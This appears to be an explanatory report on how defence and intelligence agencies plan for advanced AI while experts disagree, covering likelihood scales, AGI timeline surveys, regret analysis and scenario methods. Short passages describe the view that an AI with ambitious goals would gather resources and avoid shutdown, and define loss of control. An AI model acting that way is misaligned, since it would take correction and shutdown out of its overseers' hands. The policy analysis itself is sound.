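# How defence and intelligence agencies plan for advanced AI while the science is disputed

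## Why agencies plan before scientists agree

Much of the work of defence and intelligence agencies concerns dangers to a state that have not yet appeared. Agencies start early because a warship, a spy satellite or a new system of codes can take ten years or more to go from decision to use. Scientific consensus (broad agreement among a field's researchers, as shown in their papers and formal assessments) may form too late for such a decision to help. Agencies therefore sometimes commit money and people while scientists still argue over whether a danger is real, how large it is or when it would come.

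American agencies have had to plan while the science was disputed before, on global cooling, remote viewing (psychics' supposed ability to see distant places), abrupt climate change, nuclear winter and quantum code-breaking. They are now doing so for advanced AI, meaning systems more capable than those now in use, including any that would match or exceed people at most intellectual work.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

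A risk, in the strict sense, has known odds. An air force that has flown one type of aircraft for thirty years can count its crashes per 100,000 flying hours, estimate how many aircraft it will lose next year and order replacements to match.

Under uncertainty, analysts cannot calculate the odds from past cases, but they broadly agree on what drives the outcome. For example, a particular government will have launched too few invasions to yield a rate for predicting whether it will invade its neighbour this year. Analysts still know to watch troop movements, fuel stocks and hospital preparations, and well-informed people who look at the same signs tend to reach similar estimates.

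Deep uncertainty means that experts do not agree on how to model a problem, how likely the outcomes are or how to value them. Advanced AI is an example, since some researchers reason about it as they would about electricity and others as they would about the arrival of a rival species. Averaging their estimates does not help in such cases. If half the experts put the probability of a danger at 2% and half at 80%, none of them believes the average of 41%, and a plan based on it suits neither of the futures they have in mind.

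### What the agencies produce

An intelligence estimate is a formal judgement by intelligence agencies about what is true or likely, given with a level of confidence. Strategic warning has the narrower purpose of telling leaders that a serious threat is forming while they still have time to change course. Warning staff decide in advance which observable signs, called indicators, would show that one course of events is becoming more likely.

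Defence ministries also plan from scenarios, which are detailed descriptions of possible futures used to test plans. A typical scenario describes a war in a given region and year against a specified enemy force. Planners then ask whether the fleet they intend to buy could cope, and they don't need to believe that the war will happen that way. Net assessment compares rival powers' strengths and weaknesses over a longer period to guide defence strategy.

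Analysts have to commit to a likelihood when they write an estimate, but planners can write a scenario without one. This makes it easier to include a danger that scientists still dispute in a scenario than in an estimate. Outsiders can also more easily mistake a scenario for a prediction.

### Likelihood and confidence

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, lays down how analysts must write about doubt. The rules are in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Intelligence Community Directive 203. An analyst who expresses a likelihood in words must take them from a fixed scale:

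| Permitted terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely; probable | 55–80% |
| very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from likelihood and depends on the quantity and quality of the source material, the soundness of the logic and how well the analyst understands the topic. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Analysts must also set out plausible alternatives to their main judgement, especially where an improbable event could have a large impact. Where appropriate, they should name the indicators that would change their minds.

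The two measures are harder to separate in practice. National Intelligence University (2024) researchers, in a paper with information up to April 2019, reviewed the directive's history and called the measures "separate but not separable". The 2007 version told analysts to state their confidence but didn't define the levels, so agencies made up their own criteria, and senior readers complained. The rule about separate sentences came from guidance that Robert Cardillo, a deputy director, issued in 2013. The researchers found that the confusion continued after that guidance, and that most products apparently defaulted to "moderate" confidence.

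They also gave two invented judgements to show how the measures limit each other. An analyst can sensibly write with moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow, but writing with low confidence that it will "almost certainly" invade is nonsense, because thin evidence cannot support near-certainty. For the same reason, an analyst with thin evidence cannot justify calling a danger "remote", and "unlikely, low confidence" may be the most reassuring judgement he or she can honestly write.

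It is not very reassuring. "Unlikely" runs up to 45%, and even its lower end is one chance in five. What a government should do about such a chance depends on the stakes, and *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* accordingly has policymakers needing assumptions about both the likelihood and the consequences of events. A simple calculation shows how the two combine. Let *p* be the probability of the danger, *L* the loss if it comes, *r* the share of that loss that preparation would prevent, and *C* the cost of preparing. Preparation pays on average when

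*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, that is, when *p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*).

If the loss would be $100 billion, a $2 billion programme would prevent half of it, and nothing else matters, the programme is worth funding when the probability of the loss is above 2/50, or 4%. Any probability that an analyst may call "unlikely" is at least five times that threshold.

Low confidence in *p* means that better evidence could raise or lower it a lot, but it does not make *p* itself smaller. Low confidence is a good reason to wait only if that evidence will arrive while there is still time to prepare.

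The calculation is weak under deep uncertainty because experts dispute *L* and *r* as well as *p*, and an official can justify almost any programme by assuming a large enough loss. Planners who trust none of the probabilities sometimes compare each plan's regret instead, which is how much worse the plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future.

### Two ways to be wrong

An agency can fail to prepare for a real danger or prepare for one that never comes. American intelligence agencies made both errors within about a year. In September 2001 they failed to stop the attacks on New York and Washington. In October 2002 they produced a flawed National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The invasion of 2003 and a fruitless search for the weapons followed. According to the National Intelligence University researchers, the two failures together led Congress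 to write standards for analysis into a 2004 law.

Defence bodies usually fear missing a threat more than raising a false alarm. A miss has a date and victims, and an inquiry can investigate who knew what. Some misses do irreparable damage. A false alarm mostly costs money, spread over many budgets and years, and it is hard to prove because when nothing happens, supporters of the programme can say that it prevented an attack. Agencies are also held responsible for attacks they fail to foresee, but not for the schools or hospitals that lose funding to their precautions.

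Iraq is the standing objection to this way of thinking, because a false alarm there led to a war. The harm a false alarm does depends on how a government responds, which can range from paying a few analysts to invading a country. Much of the advice on disputed dangers therefore concentrates on no-regrets measures, which are worth taking whichever scenario comes true. They reduce the harm of missing a real danger while keeping the harm of a false alarm small. People often disagree about whether a given measure qualifies.

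### What experts dispute about advanced AI

The dispute begins with the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. There is no agreed test for it. In September 2025 about 80 people from government, industry and research met in the US Capitol to discuss what AGI would mean for national security. The Federation of American Scientists' record of the meeting, *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), lists several definitions that speakers offered. These included as much general cognitive labour as computing power allows, a "deception machine" that leaves governments in a lasting fog of war, and a system that can automate the process of automation. An official watching for one of these could miss the others.

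The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains the most carefully specified figures on when AGI might arrive. In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed experts (AI scientists, company staff, economists and policy researchers) and superforecasters, who have strong records in prediction. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening before 2039 and a 25% chance of it happening after 2065. The superforecasters' median year is 2047.

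Multiplying those medians gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2039, though this is a rough estimate because the medians may come from different people. On ODNI's scale, 40% is "unlikely" and 20% is on the border between "unlikely" and "very unlikely", so a government that prepared only for likely events would not prepare for AGI by either date.

The medians also hide how much the forecasts vary. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in earlier rounds of the same panel to each expert's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between experts. New results may reduce an expert's own uncertainty, but disagreement among experts who have already seen much the same results is harder to remove.

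The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gives much shorter estimates in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Its milestone is the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August the group had shortened its timelines slightly again. A third author, Brendan Halstead, considered the group's model overconfident and gave the milestone a 60% chance by January 2030, compared with the model's 70%. An automated coder falls well short of AGI, and the forecasts assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it. The group's dates are therefore not directly comparable with the institute's, though the gap is too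 wide for definitions alone to explain.

Demis Hassabis, who founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, has an even shorter timeline. In October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). A survey of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran the same month, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), found that 22.3% believed AGI already exists and 3.9% thought it impossible. Slightly over half believed it needs a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small and respondents answered online, so the percentages deserve little weight. It is more telling that researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists, as well as about when it might arrive.

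Track records may help to choose between them. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. The institute's own survey also suggests that experts underestimate progress. Experts were asked to forecast the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with 80% success, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Their median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, but METR had already recorded 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

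Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such measures come from well-defined tasks with clear pass marks. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the work is messier, he finds that the length of task AI could handle at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Todd and Naam can both be right, since forecasters may have underestimated how well AI does on tests and still overestimate how soon it will do a researcher's job.

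That last point bears on a second dispute, over whether AI research will become self-accelerating. AI systems would speed up the research that produces better AI systems, which would speed it up further. Doubters point to steps that better software cannot speed up. In August the AI Futures Project itself lowered the probability of very fast acceleration in its model, after allowing for the new training that software improvements need before they take effect. Lifland suspects that data shortages would lengthen the timelines a little. In the Cybernews survey, 26.2% of researchers thought that self-improving AI already exists, while 35% put it between three and 25 years away.

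Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrict or shut down an AI system that is acting against their wishes. There are hardly any useful forecasts of it. The closest question in the Cybernews survey was whether self-improving AI could pose a major risk to humanity within five years; 30.4% called this very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible and 7.8% not plausible at all. A major risk could take forms other than loss of control, and respondents rated plausibility rather than giving probabilities.

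### Why the same evidence divides them

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (May 2026) gives the most useful account of the disagreement. It sorts opinion into three views of where AI is going.

Proponents of the "mirage" view think people and companies have credited a limited technology with great powers it lacks. They compare AI with cryptocurrencies and with earlier AI booms that ended in disappointment, and they worry about fraud, wasted investment and officials distracted from systems that do not work. Those who hold the "normal technology" view think AI is powerful in the way steam and electricity were, and that its effects will arrive over decades as institutions reorganise around it. They emphasise the dangers of unreliable systems in critical places, people trusting those systems too much, and more people gaining dangerous skills. Those who hold the "autonomous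 power" view expect systems that act for themselves and may surpass people within years. They argue that a system pursuing almost any ambitious goal has reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, so even well-meaning developers could lose control of it.

The camps interpret a jump in METR's measure differently. The autonomous power camp sees it as showing the pace of change and thinks the curve can be extrapolated. The normal technology camp asks whether the system succeeds every time or only half the time, and how long a hospital or an army would take to rely on it. Mirage sceptics doubt the benchmark. They all read the number correctly but disagree about which object matters (the model, the organisation using it or the market selling it), which historical precedent fits, and whether AI can be an actor at all. More test results of the same kind will not settle those questions.

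The Federation's position should be read with some caution. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, paid for both of the Federation's reports and helped convene the meetings behind them, and the May report examines global risk largely through the normal technology and autonomous power views. Participants at the Capitol meeting broadly agreed that uncertainty strengthens the case for early planning. That argument holds for cheap preparations but is much weaker for expensive ones, because the danger may turn out to be small.

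The Federation of American Scientists warns that governments that act too early may lock in weak or misdirected rules, while those that wait may face harms that are hard to reverse. It calls this the "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report 2026, because capabilities change quickly and evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Measures such as better testing, more openness about what systems can do, and officials able to judge developers' claims for themselves could win support from more than one camp. For more burdensome measures, the Federation suggests asking what evidence would support or undermine the case and whether it is likely to arrive in time. New evidence about the pace of progress arrives every few months, but those who most fear loss of control think the first conclusive evidence of it might come only when it happens.

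## How scenario methods work

Officials who cannot wait for conclusive evidence can use several methods to choose between plans without agreeing on how likely each outcome is. RAND, a non-profit research institute that has advised the American armed forces since the 1940s, developed most of them. Each method has a different starting point, which largely determines what its users overlook.

### Stories built from driving forces

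Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND in the 1950s, took the word "scenario" from the film industry and used it for step-by-step accounts of how a nuclear war might start and end. No two nuclear powers had ever fought, and Kahn thought that writing out events in sequence would force planners to face details they could skip in a general discussion. Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell adopted scenarios around 1970. Peter Schwartz, who led Shell's scenario team in the 1980s, later co-founded Global Business Network, a consultancy that taught the method to companies and government departments. In 2003 it wrote a scenario about abrupt climate change for the Pentagon.

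A group using this method begins with a decision, such as whether to build a port. Its members list the forces that could affect the result, such as population, technology, prices and politics. Some are nearly fixed, like the number of people who will be 20 in 2045, all of whom have already been born. The group then picks the two remaining forces that matter most and are hardest to predict. In the version that Global Business Network made popular, the group draws these as crossing axes and writes a story for each of the four quadrants. It then tests the decision in each story and notes early signs that would show which story is coming true.

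*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) retells an example from Schwartz. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field off Norway. The case for building it assumed that gas prices would stay where they had been for nearly ten years. European governments had informally agreed to limit the Soviet share of their gas and oil markets to 35%. Better relations with Moscow could end that agreement, let in cheap Soviet gas and bring prices down. Shell's planners therefore wrote a scenario called the "Greening of Russia", in which the Soviet Union restructured its economy and opened up to the West. They also listed people who might lead such a change, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser, which gave Shell a sign that the scenario was unfolding.

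This is weak evidence for the method. Schwartz did not describe what Shell then did, so Dewar and colleagues could only presume that Shell used the responses it had worked out. It is also hard to judge the method from one success without knowing how many other scenarios led to no such success.

When the method fails, the choice of axes is usually the cause, because four stories built from two forces cannot include a danger that depends on a third. Dewar writes in a 2002 book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, that outside consultants often produce detailed, well-researched scenarios without seriously involving the organisation that ordered them, and that its planners then struggle to connect the stories with their own choices.

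### The reasonable worst case

The UK government plans for national emergencies using an internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of that assessment, covers 87 risks and eight linked scenarios, ranging from heavy snow to an attack on a NATO ally.

For each risk, officials write a reasonable worst case, the most severe version they judge plausible enough to prepare for. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, which then ran the assessment, explained in guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that without a common standard, officials might compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another. The scenario had to be challenging but plausible, and officials had to support it with material such as intelligence reports, reliable data or historical precedent.

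Officials then score the scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the likelihood scale:

| Score | Chance of the scenario occurring |
|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | above 25% |

The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for attacks, because malicious threats change faster. Much of this scale covers probabilities that American analysts would call "remote", and its top band starts at a figure they would call "unlikely". The scale suits planners better than one centred on even odds, because a 1% chance of a catastrophe may justify extensive preparation while a 0.1% chance may not.

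The impact score covers harm to people, essential services, the economy and security, among other things, and depends mainly on the most severe consequences. Experts from industry, charities, universities and local bodies challenge the results. The government then places each risk on a grid of likelihood against impact. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, for example, scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, on the assumption that up to half the population falls ill. Employers can use that assumption to estimate how many staff might be absent at once.

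The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which uses a similar method, warns that these scenarios are not predictions of the most likely outcome. A more serious problem than misreading them is that officials must decide which extremes to leave out. The 2017 edition of the register assumed that an outbreak of a new infectious disease might kill up to 100 people in Britain, and it treated pandemic influenza as the far greater danger. Covid-19 then killed more than 200,000. Officials had a reasonable worst case for both kinds of disease, but the one for new infectious diseases was far too mild.

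Bias can also enter through the scoring. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), the department or public body that owns a risk is responsible for assessing its likelihood and impact. A department may score a risk low to avoid work or high to win money, so it is important that the outside experts challenge the scores.

The grid is also badly suited to gradual change. The government treats the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and assesses it by a separate method. Departments must then show how AI could worsen the sudden emergencies on the grid, such as by making cyber attacks faster and easier. This approach treats AI as something that worsens other emergencies, but a sudden loss of control would be an emergency in its own right.

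Britain also prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, which gives it some protection against choosing the wrong scenario. Stockpiles and response teams are useful whether a storm, a saboteur or a software fault cuts off the electricity.

### Assumption-based planning

In the late 1980s, the US Army ran an exercise called Army 21 to work out how it should fight up to 30 years ahead. Its planners had been projecting current trends, which produced a believable future that followed smoothly from the present. James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND thought trends had little predictive power over such a long period. They started instead from the Army's existing plans and asked what would have to be true for those plans to work.

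Planners first list a plan's assumptions, including unwritten ones. They then identify the assumptions that are both "load-bearing" (the plan depends heavily on them) and vulnerable (a plausible event within the planning period could break them). For each of these, they define signposts, which are events or thresholds that show the assumption is weakening. They also define shaping actions to influence whether the assumption holds, and hedging actions to prepare for its failure.

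Dewar explains the terms with a plan for a first date on a restaurant patio. The plan depends on good weather, so a forecast of rain that morning is a signpost. Booking a table is a shaping action because it improves the chance of getting a good one. So is repairing an unreliable car, while asking a neighbour in advance whether you could borrow theirs is a hedge. The planner is most likely to overlook the assumption that the guest likes seafood.

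The team questioned 16 specialists to find vulnerable assumptions for Army 21, and 14 of them completed all three rounds. The team asked them to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years and knew only that there had been no major nuclear war. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing what the Army now did. After the first round, they saw one another's questions and could revise their own.

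This made the specialists reveal which changes would matter without having to predict any of them. One asked whether the United Nations had become united and strong enough to enforce its sanctions. If it had, the assumption that the US Army would keep playing a primary part in global stability could fail. The team chose four such assumptions, each paired with a change that could make it fail, and a workshop developed each pair into a detailed future in which the assumption had already failed.

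The result is a list of signposts and actions, each tied to a particular assumption, so planners know which part of the plan to change when a signpost appears. The scenarios are relevant because each describes the failure of something the organisation relies on.

Planners can still discard the wrong assumption. The Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. Dewar and colleagues list several ways that could have changed, including an invasion, a European request to leave and American public opinion. In the event, the Soviet threat disappeared, though that would not have seemed the most plausible possibility on the list. The team therefore advises against shortening the list early, although a long list soon becomes unmanageable.

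Evidence that the method improves plans comes mainly from its inventors. In 1987 they noticed that a proposed Army doctrine assumed an American lead in sophisticated long-range weapons, and the Army revised it to address the importance of keeping that lead. In late 2000 they told a manufacturer that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue, but the market fell before the company had fully considered a downturn. These examples show that the method can find hidden assumptions, but not that an organisation did better as a result. Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that no short-term test could prove a planning method's worth, and propose judging it by whether planners find it useful. That is a weak test, because planners may enjoy an exercise that has no effect on their plans.

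The method also needs an existing plan, and its inventors found it most useful for mature ones, in which organisations have already made hard choices about resources. A government facing a new kind of danger may have no such plan.

### Robust decision making and regret

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed robust decision making at RAND from the early 1990s. Lempert and Popper recall that they were working on climate change and eastern Europe's move to market economies, while Bankes, a computer scientist, was asking how imperfect models could help with the next war instead of the last one. In all three cases, analysts had models but little reason to trust any single result.

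In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes ask which actions today fit our long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring. In a 2015 set of slides, Lempert describes the aim as a robust strategy rather than an optimal one. A robust strategy does acceptably well across many plausible futures, even if, in each of them, some other strategy would do better. A conventional analyst instead settles on a best estimate of the future and looks for the plan that does best in it.

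Planners propose a strategy and give a range of values for every quantity that experts dispute, such as the size of the danger or the cost of countermeasures. A computer simulates the strategy in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of those values. Classification software then identifies the conditions shared by the futures in which the strategy fails. Planners use the result to amend the strategy, often by adding steps to take only if conditions change, and run the simulation again.

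Analysts often judge a plan by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best plan for the same future. Suppose a government faces a disputed danger that may come soon, late or never, and it can wait, make moderate preparations or fund a full programme. The table gives invented figures for the total cost of preparation and damage, in billions of pounds, with the regret in brackets.

| Plan | Soon | Late | Never | Worst regret |
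|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 (65) | 40 (20) | 0 (0) | 65 |
| Moderate preparation | 40 (5) | 20 (0) | 10 (10) | 10 |
| Full programme | 35 (0) | 35 (15) | 35 (35) | 35 |

If the danger comes soon, the full programme is cheapest at 35, so a government that waited and paid 100 has a regret of 65. If the danger never comes, waiting is cheapest, and the full programme wastes 35. Moderate preparation is best in only one of the three futures, but it is never more than 10 worse than the best plan. A government that wants to keep its worst regret small would choose it, without having to estimate any probabilities.

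Probabilities can be added as a check. Suppose the danger will come either soon, with probability *p*, or never. Waiting then costs 100*p* on average, and moderate preparation costs 40*p* + 10(1 − *p*). Moderate preparation is cheaper when

100*p* > 10 + 30*p*, that is, when *p* > 1/7.

A chance of about 14% is therefore enough to justify it. The full programme is the cheapest of the three only if the chance exceeds 5/6, or about 83%.

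If moderate preparation works badly, and its total cost is 90 instead of 40 when the danger comes soon, its worst regret rises to 55. The full programme then has the lowest worst regret, at 35. The probability of early danger above which moderate preparation is cheaper than waiting rises from 1 in 7 to 1 in 2. But the full programme becomes cheaper than waiting at 35%, and by 1 in 2 it is cheaper than both, so moderate preparation is no longer the cheapest plan at any probability.

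If two officials both put the chance of "soon" at 25% but disagree about whether preparation works, the one who thinks it works should prepare moderately and the other should wait. The assumed effectiveness of preparation can matter as much as the probability of the danger, although public debate usually focuses on the probability.

In this small example, algebra shows that moderate preparation has the smallest worst regret as long as its cost in the "soon" case stays below 70. Analysts use robust decision making to find such thresholds when dozens of quantities are disputed and the answer isn't obvious. Officials can then investigate the quantity that the choice depends on, which may be easier than settling the whole scientific dispute.

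Minimising regret still requires estimates of losses. Suppose the damage is ten times greater and the full programme still prevents all of it. If the danger comes soon, waiting costs 1,000 and moderate preparation costs 310, because it lets through 30% of the damage. The full programme costs 35 as before and has by far the smallest worst regret. Assuming a large enough loss can therefore justify a programme here too, even if the future in which it occurs is unlikely. With robust decision making, anyone can remove that future and run the analysis again to see how including it affects the result, but the method cannot establish whether it should be included.

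The other weakness is that a computer can vary the quantities analysts put into the model, but it cannot add a cause that nobody thought of. Where experts disagree about how a danger works, as they do about advanced AI, thousands of simulated futures may all contain the same mistake.

### "Day After" exercises

In a tabletop exercise, officials or experts play decision-makers facing an invented crisis. In RAND's "Day After" exercises, first run for the US Air Force after the Cold War, participants work through the crisis and then consider what governments should have done to prevent it.

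*"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes the original series, which was about the spread of nuclear weapons. Groups of six to 12 people acted as advisers to an American president. On "the day of", they faced a critical change in the nuclear balance, such as a new nuclear power threatening to use its weapons. On "the day after", somebody had used a nuclear weapon. The exercise then went back months or years to "the day before", and the groups considered which policies would make the crisis less likely or less harmful. At each stage they wrote a memo to the president.

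To find out what Washington's defence specialists thought, the team considered using a questionnaire but rejected it, partly because percentages would suggest more precision than it could claim. It also rejected games between opposing sides, because each game might go differently, making comparison difficult. It chose a format in which every group faced the same events.

More than 200 people took part in four scenarios, set in the former Soviet Union, the Middle East, Korea and South Asia. Most concluded that copying the 1990 build-up of forces in Saudi Arabia would be a serious mistake against an enemy with a small nuclear arsenal that could survive attack. Most preferred to stay out of the crises in the former Soviet Union and South Asia. The main schools of thought favoured military action in the Middle East and Korea, with a strong preference for conventional weapons. Planners can use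 such results to find disagreements and gaps in existing plans.

Millot and colleagues claim no statistical relevance for their findings, and they chose the participants themselves. Of the 239 people they list, 39 came from RAND and 32 from the Air Staff, the headquarters staff of the Air Force, which paid for the study. They concluded that air power was uniquely suited to the missions their work implied. They may have been right, but with this sponsor and these participants they were unlikely to conclude that the Air Force mattered less.

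Designers can also influence results through the options they offer. RAND ran a "Day After" exercise on cyber attacks six times between January and June 1995, with officials and industry representatives. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes the scenario as a conflict around 2000 in which Iran threatened Saudi Arabia. The idea of a minimum set of information systems that would keep the United States functioning during an attack may have been a good one, but it came from the designers, not the participants. Participants found it very attractive, although they were unsure how to achieve it, and the report recommended a feasibility study.

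RAND has also combined the tabletop format with assumption-based planning. RAND's *A Wargame Method for Assessing Risk and Resilience of Military Command-and-Control Organizations* describes a one- or two-day event for 12 to 24 people to compare ways of organising a military command. More recently, RAND has run crisis exercises about AGI.

### Indicators and triggers

The methods described so far help planners decide what to prepare for. To decide when to act, planners attach triggers to the indicators that warning staff watch. A trigger is the value of an indicator at which a named action is to begin. For example, the water level in a reservoir is an indicator, and if a rule bans garden hoses once the reservoir falls to 40% full, 40% is the trigger.

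To be useful, an indicator must appear often when the scenario is coming true and seldom otherwise. Suppose officials give a scenario a 10% chance, and a certain sign appears in 80% of cases where such a scenario is on its way. If the sign also appears in 40% of other cases, seeing it should raise their estimate only to 18%:

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.18.

If it appears in only 10% of other cases, their estimate should rise to 47%. An official who remembers only that the sign "usually comes before" the danger will find both results equally alarming.

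The Army 21 workshop found technical indicators easier to choose than political ones. Armies usually demonstrate a new weapon a fairly predictable time before they deploy it, so a demonstration gives both a warning and a rough timetable. Signs that the United Nations was replacing the United States as the world's policeman were much harder to define. One peacekeeping mission would not prove it, and even seven in a row would be open to dispute. The workshop tried hard but found no single event that would clearly mark the change.

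Some dangers may give no clear sign before they cause harm. In the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, the effectiveness of anti-tank weapons came as a surprise on the battlefield. For cases like this, Dewar and colleagues recommend hedging immediately instead of waiting for a signpost. The same reasoning would apply to loss of control over AI if there were no conclusive evidence until it happened.

Analysts also have little data on rare events from which to choose indicators. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) found that governments and researchers had gathered data on past conflicts unsystematically, and that individuals' decisions were difficult to model even with good secret intelligence. Its example is the fruit seller who triggered the Arab Spring by setting himself on fire. Analysts could have measured the anger that made an uprising possible without being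 able to predict when it would start. The paper nevertheless identified better tracking of conflict indicators as one of the two most promising uses of AI in strategic warning.

A trigger can fail even when its indicator works. If a stockpile takes three years to build, a trigger that gives one year's notice comes too late. Setting the trigger lower gives more time but causes more false alarms, and after several, officials may stop responding. An opponent may also fake the indicator. Perhaps most often, the indicator reaches the trigger value and people who dislike the agreed action find reasons why this case is different.

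One answer is to make the response automatic. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) suggests a climate policy with a "safety valve", which would ensure that countries cut emissions but stop the cuts from becoming too expensive. Such a rule works best where the indicator is a price or another quantity that both sides accept. There is no equally accepted measure of how close an AI system is to escaping human control.

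### Do scenarios improve judgement?

Consultants who sell scenario exercises claim that imagining different futures cures overconfidence. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who scored experts' political forecasts for about two decades, tested this claim. The economics site Econlib (2006) summarises his main finding as open-minded "foxes" predicting better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory. Foxes did not predict better in the scenario experiments.

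Tetlock asked experts to break broad outcomes into more detailed ways they could happen and to judge the probability of each. The exercise inflated their estimates, and the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. It inflated the foxes' estimates more than the hedgehogs', apparently because the foxes could imagine more routes to each outcome and found them believable.

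The conjunction fallacy is a related mistake, in which people judge a detailed story to be more likely than one of its parts. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1983. They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. A second group, asked about the same break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland, gave a higher probability. A break with an invasion cannot be more likely than a break alone, but the invasion supplies a reason for the break and so makes the story more convincing.

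Scenario writers explain how one event leads to the next. If a story has five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has only a 33% chance of coming true. Readers who find every step likely may easily think the ending is likely too.

A large randomised trial produced a more favourable result. The research agency of the American intelligence services sponsored a forecasting tournament that began in 2011. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned volunteers to about 45 minutes of training in scenarios, the same amount of training in probability, or no training. In the first year, the researchers scored forecasts by nearly 1,600 people on 85 questions about world events. People with scenario training forecast more accurately than those with none, but those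 with probability training did better still.

Training made a modest difference to forecasting accuracy in the study by Mellers and colleagues, which scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). Among people working alone, early forecasts averaged 0.44 with no training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. Among people working in teams, final forecasts were slightly worse with scenario training (0.24) than with none (0.22).

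Tetlock co-authored the trial, and its scenario training warned against the errors he had found earlier. It taught people to imagine more possibilities without predicting too much change, writing incoherent stories or letting probabilities add up to more than 100%. The two results are therefore compatible. Scenarios can mislead people who haven't learned to avoid these errors and help those who have, although learning to reason about probability helps more.

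The cyber exercises of 1995 had no such safeguard. Molander and colleagues report that participants' view of the size of the problem almost always shifted during the exercise. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) write in a shorter account, *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace*, that people, themselves included, took the threat far more seriously the more they learned about it and debated it. Participants may have been learning about a real danger that they had underestimated, and the later growth of cyber attacks suggests that many were. But spending several hours working through a vivid story would probably raise people's estimates of an imaginary danger too. Nobody can separate the two effects without a comparison group that received the same facts and no story.

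Defenders reply that scenarios are meant to test plans, and that estimating odds is a separate job. A fire drill shows a hospital whether its doors open and its staff know the way out, regardless of how likely a fire is. Dewar and colleagues similarly tell planners to concentrate on what could happen and to resist narrowing the possibilities to their own best guess.

The reply is convincing for a method such as assumption-based planning, where the main result is a list of weaknesses in a plan. It is weaker when someone has to decide how much to spend on fixing them. Britain's register gives each worst case a likelihood score, and an American official choosing between two programmes needs some idea of which danger is more likely. People who have just spent a day working through one of the scenarios are poorly placed to judge that. Planners can reduce this problem by collecting probability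 estimates before the exercise from people who will not take part, and by checking that the estimates for competing futures add up to 100%.

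## Two intelligence bets that failed: global cooling and remote viewing

The CIA took up two doubtful scientific ideas in the early 1970s. It began funding research into remote viewing in 1972, and American agencies continued the work until 1995. In August 1974 its analysts wrote two papers that treated a small group of climatologists' forecast of global cooling as close to the view of the whole field. The world warmed instead, and remote viewing never produced usable intelligence.

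### The climate papers of August 1974

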